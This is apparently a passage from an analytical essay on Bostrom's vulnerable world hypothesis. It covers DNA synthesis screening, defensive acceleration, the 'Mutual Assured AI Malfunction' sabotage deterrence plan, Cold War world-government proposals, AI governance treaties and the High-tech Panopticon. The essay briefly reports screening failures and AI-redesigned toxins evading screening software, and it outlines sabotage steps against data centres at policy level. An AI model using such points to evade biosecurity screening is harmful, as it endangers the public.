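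Bostrom calls the policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones differential technological development. It could help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order still matters. Suppose a new weapon carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each month until a defence is ready. If the defence will arrive on a fixed date, delaying the weapon by six months removes about six percentage points of risk. Inventors often say that somebody else will build a thing if they don't, but Bostrom replies that their work would be a waste of money if it made no difference to the timing.

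The policy gives no lasting protection if the defence is much harder to invent than the weapon, and it requires people to know which technologies to slow. They might learn this from Ćirković's map of possible technologies, but the map wouldn't stop anyone from pursuing the dangerous branches, and a ban on them would need cooperation that is doubtful under premise 2. Ćirković accepts that Bostrom could count the map as a form of extra caution. In a footnote, he suggests that people could one day test risky technologies in space settlements, far from everyone else, though he doesn't expect this soon.

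### Motives, secrets and caution

Bostrom is more hopeful about changing motives when only a few governments could cause the damage than when almost anyone could. The "safe first strike" scenario, for example, would be much less alarming if the nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

For harms that many people cause together, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a percentage of their annual income but would devastate civilization if half the world's people took it. Judging partly by how little most people give to global charity, he guesses that a gain of less than 1 per cent would be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a gain of 2 per cent, this would prevent disaster only where the gain lay between 1 and 2 per cent.

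Bostrom concedes that people may sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than they would to do good. Governments could also use a tax to remove the temptation, without changing anyone's character. If the harmful action saved people 1 per cent of their income, a 2 per cent tax on those who took it would be enough, provided officials could identify them. This remedy still depends on cooperation, because enough countries would have to impose the tax.

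Bostrom considers secrecy a stopgap at best, and it fails in his easy nukes story. American agencies failed to block strong encryption methods that researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s. When scientists argued over whether to publish research on bird flu, the dispute may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Bostrom admits that the record is biased, since nobody hears about the secrets that scientists keep. A stopgap is still useful if people use the extra time to build defences.

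Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual even if the police catch every offender, but it can still work on everyone who wants to survive, including most governments.

Caution by a single inventor could prevent accidents, but it does little if others press ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recount in *Superintelligence Strategy* that during the atomic bomb project, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how large a risk of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable. Compton said three in a million. The Americans set this limit for themselves, and a rival in a hurry could have set a higher one.

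### Screening orders for DNA

Controlling materials has worked well against real nuclear weapons but would fail against hypothetical "easy nukes" made from widely available ingredients. Its usefulness against a new danger depends on whether that danger requires something that few suppliers can provide.

DNA synthesis may be a bottleneck in biology. Most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and since 2009 many of the largest companies have agreed to check their customers and compare the requested sequences with those of known pathogens. Bostrom goes further and suggests that a few closely monitored providers could offer synthesis as a service, rather than letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine.

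In work published in 2018, Canadian researchers recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially ordered DNA for about $100,000. They were experts, and horsepox isn't a danger to people, but screening DNA orders would be one of the few chances to stop a malicious team from doing the same with smallpox.

Screening is far from reliable at present and needs constant repair, but it can be improved. In a test reported in 2024, a team that included the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. They then helped the software's makers improve it, after which it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

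A larger difficulty is that market share is a poor measure of protection. If companies that make 90 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA screened perfectly, an attacker would order from the rest. Bostrom similarly notes that people with bad intentions can look for a country with laxer security rules in bioscience. He adds that these rules concentrate on physical samples, although information is increasingly the greater concern. Good screening therefore requires nearly every country with a DNA industry to take part, but it doesn't require a government above them or surveillance of people who never order DNA.

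### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the protective half of Bostrom's policy into a political programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin thinks that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but that AI deserves unusual care. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power". That complaint would apply most clearly to a global guardian.

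Buterin's alternative is "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. The themes listed for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, include defences against disease, secure software, stronger physical infrastructure and better ways for the public to work out what is true. If attacks rarely succeed, people have less reason to hand power to a protector. In an interview, Buterin argued that islands have tended to produce freer and more open societies than the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. The generalization is shaky, since Japan is an island country that its shoguns kept largely closed for more than two centuries.

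It isn't clear who would pay for the defences. Nielsen points out that much of safety is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little. A café owner who installs good air filters also protects everyone the customers would have infected later, but those people don't pay for the filters. Nielsen thinks that both Bostrom and Buterin leave this problem unsolved. Some investors are trying to help by funding defensive start-ups. One programme, advertised by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, pays founders a stipend for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. But start-ups need customers, and the worst gaps are in protection that nobody has a private reason to buy.

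Nielsen suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps with an "AI danger tax" that resembles a carbon tax. He acknowledges that this tax would be hard to set, because the worst harms lie in the future and the same AI models may also do a great deal of good. He also worries that answering every technological danger with more technology gives power to the people who build it. That worry applies to defensive acceleration too, even though it emphasizes decentralization.

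In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) himself considered giving international bodies the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two in an emergency. He would turn to this measure, which is neither decentralized nor purely defensive, only if legal liability for AI's harms proved too weak. The power would be global, though much narrower than a guardian's.

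### When defence can win

Whether defensive acceleration can work depends on the balance of offence and defence, meaning how much an attacker must spend to beat a defender. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance shifts as both sides invest more, rather than whether a technology favours one side. In its models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, when both armies are small, an invader can choose among gaps in the defence of a long border, but these gaps close as the armies grow.

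A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side has the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. Defenders repair what they find, so the attacker needs a flaw that the defenders missed. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defenders miss it is *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

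| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

As AI makes searching cheaper, both sides move down the table. Software should first become more dangerous and then safer.

The hopeful figures in the table depend on defenders installing their repairs. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that power grids and water systems often run old software for years, because operators can't shut them down or the original maker has gone out of business. If both sides found all ten flaws but each repair had a 10 per cent chance of never reaching a particular power station, the attacker would still have a 65 per cent chance of getting in. The number of flaws also matters. With a thousand flaws instead of ten, an attacker would almost certainly get in even if each side found 99 per cent of them.

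Biology looks worse for defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage because a pathogen copies itself while scientists are still working on a cure. If every new pathogen needs its own vaccine, defenders have to solve many separate problems. But clean indoor air and good masks work against most airborne diseases, including new ones. So defence has its best chance where one measure blocks many attacks and people can put it in place beforehand.

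Partial progress towards defence could even do harm in conflicts between states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states in which an intermediate offensive advantage is the worst, whereas *Costs of Anarchy* models usually treat any advantage to the attacker as bad. At that intermediate level, states spend heavily on weapons to deter attacks, and the wars that happen are large. With a strong offensive advantage, wars are likely but shorter and cheaper. That last result would hardly apply to nuclear war, where a quick victory could still kill millions.

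### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen also asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats and leaves them at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though by "provable" he means very strong guarantees, some mathematical and some practical, rather than strict proof. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. He thinks designers have neglected some obvious safeguards, such as outside oversight, competition, and dividing the work between organizations with different motives.

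Nielsen's surveillance proposal is more a gentler form of preventive policing than an alternative to it, and he has not yet worked out a design. He suspects that there are better answers than Bostrom's but doesn't say what they are. If the surveillance he proposes proved possible, it would weaken the objections to a global guardian as much as the argument for one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote their paper, have a different plan for rivalry between states over AI. They consider a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. That state could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Its rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project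 before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already exists. Rivals could start by spying, then secretly damage the system's training, then openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. A state could bury its data centre, but this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and saboteurs could strike in the meantime.

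To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections. They suggest that an AI inspector might one day check a site and report only whether it follows the rules, without revealing secrets.

Threats of this kind wouldn't deter terrorists, so the plan also includes non-proliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and sellers would need a licence that named the buyer. A chip could estimate its own location from how long signals take to reach it, and shut down if someone had smuggled it abroad.

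The plan also bears on how anyone could create an AI steward. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a national project to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because China would not stand by while the United States gained the power to give it orders. If they are right, a state that tried to build a guardian for the world would invite the same sabotage as one that wanted to conquer it, since its rivals would have no reason to believe that it only meant to protect them.

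Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the nuclear comparison in a 2025 commentary, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued the same year that governments may be unable to see how much progress their rivals have made. Arnold's objection seems the most serious. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a training run was about to produce something decisive. It could start a war over an ordinary commercial product if it judged too hastily, and the threat would have failed if it waited too long.

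The plan also has a tension between hiding sabotage and deterring rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong anyway, which gives saboteurs cover. But a state that mistakes sabotage for a software fault isn't deterred by it, so the attacks that are safest for the saboteur also deter least. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. At best it would gain time, as secrecy and delay do.

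### How general must protection be?

Bostrom objects that targeted measures cover only some scenarios, but policing and global governance have gaps too. They can't prevent an accident caused by a hidden danger, and he mentions that leaders with great surveillance powers might be more prone to the foolish decisions that cause one. No guardian can provide "general" protection if that means protection against every possible black ball. If it means protection against a wide range of them, a guardian differs from a patchwork of smaller measures only in degree.

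Bostrom also makes the patchwork look weaker than it is by considering its parts separately. If an attacker had to get past five independent obstacles, such as secrecy, vetting, DNA screening, the fear of punishment and good public health, and each stopped half of all attempts, together they would stop about 97 per cent. Real obstacles aren't independent, though. A trained insider may already know the secret, have passed the vetting and own a synthesis machine, and so could defeat three of the five at once.

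A guardian should get credit only for the risk it removes beyond what the patchwork removes. Suppose the chance of a devastating invention in the next century is 10 per cent. If the patchwork prevented 60 per cent of such disasters and a guardian 90 per cent, the remaining risks would be 4 per cent and 1 per cent. A reduction of three percentage points, not nine, would then have to justify the guardian's dangers. These figures are invented, but anyone who defends premise 6 needs real estimates of both remaining risks.

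The best argument for the guardian concerns dangers that nobody has foreseen. Its police would watch people, not particular technologies, so they might notice someone assembling a weapon that is on no screening list. Some smaller measures are similarly broad within their own field, as clean air is against airborne disease. But all the smaller measures together would do almost nothing against something like easy nukes, which many people could make from common materials and nobody could defend against. Premise 3 is right about that kind of danger. Nobody has found one, but a government that waited until somebody did might have only days to respond.

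A patchwork of separate measures that could control the risks from engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and AI would undermine the claim that the world needs a guardian now. Bostrom's reason for stronger control would still apply, with less weight, as long as an invention like easy nukes was possible. His comparison leaves out one advantage of the patchwork, that governments can replace a failed screening rule or chip control while the other measures stay in place.

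## World government proposals of the nuclear age

After 1945 many scientists, lawyers and politicians made much the same argument about the atomic bomb, a weapon that already existed. They thought it had made a world of rival states too dangerous to continue, and that bans and promises would not contain it. In 1946 the American government proposed that an international authority take over atomic energy.

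People had reasoned this way about earlier weapons. Between the world wars, fear of bombers led some to propose international control of aviation. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, American lawyers discussed an international strike force in 1944, but enthusiasm faded within months. Hiroshima revived the idea in a stronger form. *Problem of World Government*, an editorial comment in a law journal, listed atomic physicists and Supreme Court justices among those who saw world government as the political counterpart of the bomb.

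### Russell and Einstein

The philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords on 28 November 1945 that atomic bombs would soon become cheaper and more destructive, that scientists might use one to set off a far larger hydrogen explosion, and that the Soviet Union would have its own bombs within a few years (Hansard, 1945). He concluded that making war rare was not enough. Unless humanity abolished great wars, he said, only a few people in remote places would survive, and they would be too unscientific to make such weapons.

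Russell had no faith in a treaty banning the bomb, because a government planning a war would lose more by obeying it than by breaking it. He also rejected handing the bomb to the United Nations, which was too weak to fight a great power. He wanted one strong international body to be the only holder of atomic weapons, and he expected it to last because habits of cooperation would grow up around it. His argument is close to premises 1, 3 and 4, except that he worried about governments and had no need to police individuals, since only a large state could build a bomb.

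Two other peers disagreed with him. Lord Perth thought it too risky to let every nation have the bomb and rely on fear to keep them all polite, like the armed customers of an old Texas saloon. Lord Maughan wanted "trustees for humanity" to hold a stock of bombs and use them against any aggressor. The trustees could be the members of the Security Council, voting without a veto, or the United States. But he thought nobody could take measures against all possible future inventions, as today's advocates of a guardian hope to do.

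Russell's reasoning led him to consider preventive war. A chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre records that in September 1945 he wrote to a friend that preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate it. Within a few years he was urging the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) quotes an audience member who remembered him recommending a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Scholars dispute how far he went. In 1959, when he was president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, he told a BBC interviewer that nobody can make such a threat of war without being prepared to carry it out.

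Several American generals also favoured preventive war, and the military analyst George Eliot proposed in 1949 that the United States should bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States held back partly because its public was tired of war and because it had few bombs and little idea where to drop them. They estimate such a strike would probably have led to a general war with millions of Soviet deaths. Anyone who believes that a world authority is the only alternative to destruction faces the same temptation, since almost any harm done in creating it will then seem justified.

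Albert Einstein also supported a world government, but without Russell's threats. In an *Atlantic Monthly* article in November 1945, he proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found one with power over all military matters and the power to intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. In an open letter to the United Nations in 1947, he suggested that if the Soviet Union refused to join, the other countries should start without it and keep membership open to it. Four Soviet scientists replied that world government was a cover for the ambitions of American monopolies.

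Einstein addressed premise 6 directly in the 1945 article. "Do I fear the tyranny of a world government? Of course I do," he said, but he feared another war more. He did not estimate either danger, and comparing them has not become much easier since.

### International ownership of the atom

The American proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The committee's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, produced most of its report in March 1946. They thought inspecting nationally owned plants would not work, partly because inspectors would know too little to recognize a threat.

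The Acheson–Lilienthal Report (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium supplies, run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, and license and inspect the rest. Any dangerous plant in national hands would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance". If a state seized the plants on its territory, other states would know and would have plants of their own.

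The committee's covering letter, in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, stresses that the agency would hold only what was dangerous and leave everyone else as much freedom as possible. This was far less than a world government. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement relied on openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment. The scheme also depended on "denaturing", a process meant to make reactor fuel useless for bombs. Other scientists correctly doubted that it would work.

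President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, to present the plan. Baruch left much of the mining and refining to private companies but made enforcement much tougher. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech of 14 June, in which he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no great power able to escape it by using its Security Council veto.

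His reason was that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which he thought left too little time for debate. He also wanted the Authority to be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives, since it could not detect misuse unless it understood the technology better than anyone else. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system was working.

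Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet reply five days later. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each government would then punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Each plan required the other side to take the larger risk first. The Commission voted in December, with ten members in favour of the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which everyone understood as a veto. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) contrasts the Commission's ambitions with the "partial measures" of the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957.

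### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. One was the order of the steps, since Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States gave up nothing comparable. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. He said Baruch was asking it to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue the game.

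Inspection created a deeper problem because inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, information that advocates of a preventive strike lacked. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied one government without seeming a mortal threat to the other. A Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation expected the controlling body to be American in practice.

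Neither government wanted the plan very much. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward to catch up soon, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

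American policy was also muddled. Truman did not know how many bombs he had, and in January 1946 military planners assumed there were 196 when the real number was about seven. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, though Wallace and others pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other states could go to war with it whatever the UN's rules were. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that after the speech delegates were already privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic".

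Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have required a very different history, such as Stalin's early death, equal military power on both sides, or a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position. In "International Control of Atomic Energy," published in *Foreign Affairs*, Oppenheimer (1948) accepted that Soviet refusal was an essential part of the explanation, but he also wanted Americans to ask why they had failed at something so important to them.

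The episode supports premise 2 but is awkward for premise 4, because the distrust that made an authority seem necessary also prevented anyone from creating one.

### Constitutions for the world

Some people thought controlling one weapon was too small an aim. In 1948 a committee at the University of Chicago, under its chancellor Robert Hutchins, published a draft constitution for a Federal Republic of the World. Voters would choose one delegate for every million people, and the delegates would elect a council of 99 members and a president. A Tribune of the People would defend minorities, and a small Chamber of Guardians would control the armed forces. The drafters thought peace depended on justice, so they gave the republic broad powers over economic life as well as weapons.

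In *World Peace through World Law* (1958), the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn returned to a narrower aim and rewrote the UN Charter article by article. States would disarm completely, in stages over about ten years and under inspection, while the UN built up a standing force of at least 200,000 volunteers. Larger countries would have more votes in the General Assembly, up to a limit, and no country would have a veto. The UN could raise its own revenue, but its powers would be limited to preventing war.

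The Clark and Sohn plan is closer to what Bostrom says would be needed, an authority that is strong on matters of survival and leaves states alone on everything else. But an authority that could disarm every state without being able to address their grievances would have to keep the peace among people who might have good reasons to rebel, a problem the Chicago drafters avoided.

### Can a government come before a community?

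The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr gave the best-known objection in "The Illusion of World Government", which *Foreign Affairs* published in April 1949. He argued that nobody can create a government by decree, and that governments can do only a little to hold a community together. Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* quotes his point that human communities had "a long history of organic cohesion" before they began deliberately to alter it. Niebuhr thought Americans were misled by their own constitution, which was written by people who already had a good deal in common. He remarked that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian.

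In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, accepted that lasting peace required a world state but thought no such state could exist until there was a world community to support it. He hoped patient diplomacy might slowly build that community.

Supporters such as Hutchins replied that law can help to form a community. The reconciliation of France and Germany after 1945 gives this some support, since European institutions contributed to it, though both countries joined voluntarily and were not asked to give up their armies. Niebuhr also conceded that a tyrant can sometimes impose a government without a community, so his objection applies only to a guardian created by consent. Bostrom's argument would allow a dominant superpower to act as guardian, and an AI steward might need even less public support. A guardian imposed by force would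 avoid Niebuhr's objection, but it would be the kind of ruler that Einstein feared.

Niebuhr and Morgenthau partly changed their position. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that around 1960, after the arrival of hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, both concluded that a world state had become logically necessary. They still had no good answer to how anyone could create one.

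### Later theories

The international relations theorist John Herz explained in 1957 why nuclear weapons seemed to require a new political order. People had accepted the territorial state, he argued, because its "hard shell" of borders and armies protected them. Bombers could fly over the shell, and nuclear weapons made the damage unlimited, so states had lost the main justification for their existence. In 1968 Herz admitted that the territorial state was lasting much better than he had expected.

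Daniel Deudney developed the idea in *Bounding Power* (2007). He too argued that nuclear weapons make states unable to protect their people, but like Kant, he feared what a world state might do to its subjects. He instead wanted states to bind one another through deep arms control, much as the founders of the United States created institutions to keep the member states from fighting one another and the central government from dominating them.

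The historian Craig thinks Deudney's proposal for mutual restraint would fail for the same reason as the plans of the 1940s, because illiberal nuclear powers would see it as an American peace. He argues that only a "Weberian" world state, one with a monopoly on legitimate force, could assure everybody that the danger was over. But he admits that the steps needed to remove the risk of nuclear war could make such a war more likely. His objection to Deudney also seems to apply more strongly to his own solution, because a government that refuses mutual restraint out of distrust of the United States is unlikely to hand over its weapons to a central authority.

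Alexander Wendt argued in "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003) that a world state will form whether or not anybody plans it. He thinks people and nations fight for recognition as equals, and better weapons make these fights more destructive. In his view, this pressure will end only when a single state recognizes everyone, which he guessed would take one or two centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls him "somewhat of an outlier" and says that practically nobody in the academic debate supports a coercive, centralized world government. Even if Wendt is right, the process could be too slow to help with an invention that arrives this century, or a war could stop it by destroying the societies involved.

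### Was the forecast wrong, or was the world lucky?

In 1946 a group of scientists published the bestseller *One World or None*. The choice in its title turned out to be too narrow, since more than eighty years after Hiroshima there is no world government and there has been no nuclear war. Some supporters of world government had given a deadline. In March 1948 a speaker in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *World Government* said that a ruinous world war was inevitable unless the United States led the UN to become a limited world government within "a very short span of time".

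The rival explanation is that the world has been lucky. That is plausible if the risk of war was about 1 per cent a year, as Lundgren estimates, but much less plausible if the risk was as high as people who expected war soon believed. At 20 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the first ten years would have been only about 11 per cent. Observation selection (the fact that only survivors can look back) cannot explain that survival either, because the arsenals of that decade were mostly too small to have killed nearly everyone.

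Russell, at least, specified that he was thinking of the future of mankind and not of the next few years, which makes his forecast much harder to refute. Even at a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a nuclear war would become more likely than not after about 700 years. The weak point is the assumption that the risk must stay constant unless there is a world authority. If the risk started at 1 per cent a year and halved every twenty years, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about one in four. Hotlines, arms treaties and safer weapons could reduce the risk in this way, though the recent record gives little reason to think they are doing so now.

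The advocates of world authority understood the physics of nuclear weapons but misjudged the politics. Russell foresaw the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet bomb, but he and others did not expect rivals to live for so long with weapons that neither could safely use. The standoff that Lord Perth compared to an armed saloon has held so far.

### An international authority over AI

Many writers on AI governance look back to the Baruch Plan. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they tend to draw cautionary lessons from its failure, though Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control in 2024. Proposals from 2025 differ in how much of the original they keep.

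The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published the strictest proposal. In its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than about a twentieth of the computing that researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 powerful AI chips at a monitored site. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

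William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought proposed that several countries jointly own a project to build highly capable AI, with the United States as the leading partner. They modeled it on Intelsat, the American-led consortium that built the first worldwide satellite network. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would mainly promote shared development and common standards.

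| Proposal | Ownership | Inspection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | The Authority owns or manages all dangerous plants | The Authority's staff can enter every country | Swift punishment, with no veto |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence (2025) | States and companies keep their chips | Members track chips and check how large clusters use them | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort |
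| Intelsat model (2025) | Member states share one developer | Members oversee their joint project | Mostly benefits for those who join |
| China's proposed organization (2025) | None | None | None |

Under the Intelsat model, the leading power would also lead the shared project, an arrangement the Soviet Union distrusted in 1946. The draft treaty avoids this by putting the United States and China in charge together, but it depends on both governments wanting it. Signore Galilei suspects that a monopoly over a dangerous technology is less practical than targeted enforcement. The campaign group ControlAI concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that AI agreements should make it politically easier for states to give up authority.

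Technical differences between nuclear technology and AI also matter. *Silicon Sovereigns* points out that nuclear energy requires specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. Advanced AI chips are somewhat similar because very few companies can make them. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead AI development, that it is harder to verify than nuclear work, and that AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling. Programmers also keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so a limit on chips that is safe today may be too loose in a few years.

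This is why the draft treaty would restrict research as well as hardware. Baruch wanted his Atomic Development Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognize cheating. Under the AI treaty, nobody could lawfully do the most dangerous research, so inspectors might know less than the people they were trying to catch. The Authority could also have concentrated its inspections on mines and large plants, whereas a few people at ordinary desks can develop a new training method.

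## Preventive policing and worldwide surveillance

The authorities that Baruch and his successors proposed would have inspected governments, mines and factories. If a few people could make a devastating weapon from common materials, inspectors would have to watch people instead. This is the policing half of premise 4, and Bostrom thinks it means intercepting anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, including people no punishment would deter.

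Bostrom accepts that this would be harder for some weapons than for others, depending on how long an attack takes, how much of the preparation an observer could see, and whether it looks different from things people should be free to do. But he finds it plausible that a state making full use of today's technology could deal with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

### The High-tech Panopticon

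Bostrom calls his illustration the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate without being seen. In it, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI uses hand movements, nearby objects and other cues to classify what the wearer is doing.

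If the AI finds something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, such as most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a state could use such a system.

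Bostrom says that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That share depends on whether GDP is measured at market exchange rates or purchasing-power parity. Market exchange rates suit cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices. Purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, suits the wages of local officers. The table uses output figures from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

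| Year | Cost of watching everyone at $140 each | Share of world GDP at market rates | Share at purchasing-power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 (projected) | $1.16 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Bostrom's claim was slightly wrong at market rates when he made it. If the price is still $140, the claim is now right by either measure. If the price had risen with American inflation since 2019, the share at market rates would be about 1.2 per cent again.

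He doesn't say what the $140 would buy. If an AI model looked at one picture every ten seconds for sixteen waking hours a day, with each picture taking 1,000 tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for data) and a million tokens costing ten cents, it would cost about $210 a year, before anyone paid for tags, officers or drones. AI prices have been falling quickly, so this could soon look cheap, but a wearer could hide a good deal in the ten seconds between pictures. Where the average income is $700 a year, $140 would be a fifth of it, so rich countries would have to pay for surveillance in poor ones.

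Bostrom thinks the system might even save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. This is in tension with his claim that the argument supports suppressing only acts that almost everybody strongly condemns, because the savings would come from using the system against other acts.

Politically, he thinks such a system could arrive after a terrible shock or through gradual drift, as people accept one convenient or profitable kind of monitoring after another. There is some evidence of drift. China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, about one for every two or three people, and AI increasingly helps to run them. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) compares prospective systems to speed cameras that could enforce any rule and fine people immediately, and warns of chilling effects on democracy. In the United States, Anthropic lost a government contract in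 a dispute over using its AI for domestic surveillance, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026). One company's refusal won't delay the spread of surveillance for long if another company will do the work.

### How reliable the police would have to be

The survival formula from the section on how many people would use such weapons also shows how effective "extremely effective" policing would have to be. Here *p* is a person's yearly chance of making an attempt that would succeed if nobody intervened. If a million people are capable of an attack and *p* is one in a million, they make about 100 such attempts in a century. If the police stop a share *s* of them, about 100(1 − *s*) get through, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − *e*^(−100(1 − *s*)).

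| Share of attempts stopped | Risk over a century, 10,000 capable people | Risk over a century, 1 million capable people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% |

If a million people were capable of causing a catastrophe, the police would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts to keep the risk of one this century below 1 per cent. American police solve only about six in ten murders, and they do so after the murders have happened.

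It would also be hard to know whether a system was this good. To be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one attempt in 10,000, testers would have to stage about 30,000 realistic plots and see it catch every one. Even then, real plotters might behave differently from the testers. The formula also treats failures as independent, but someone who found a way to fool the AI could tell others, and the next hundred attempts might all succeed.

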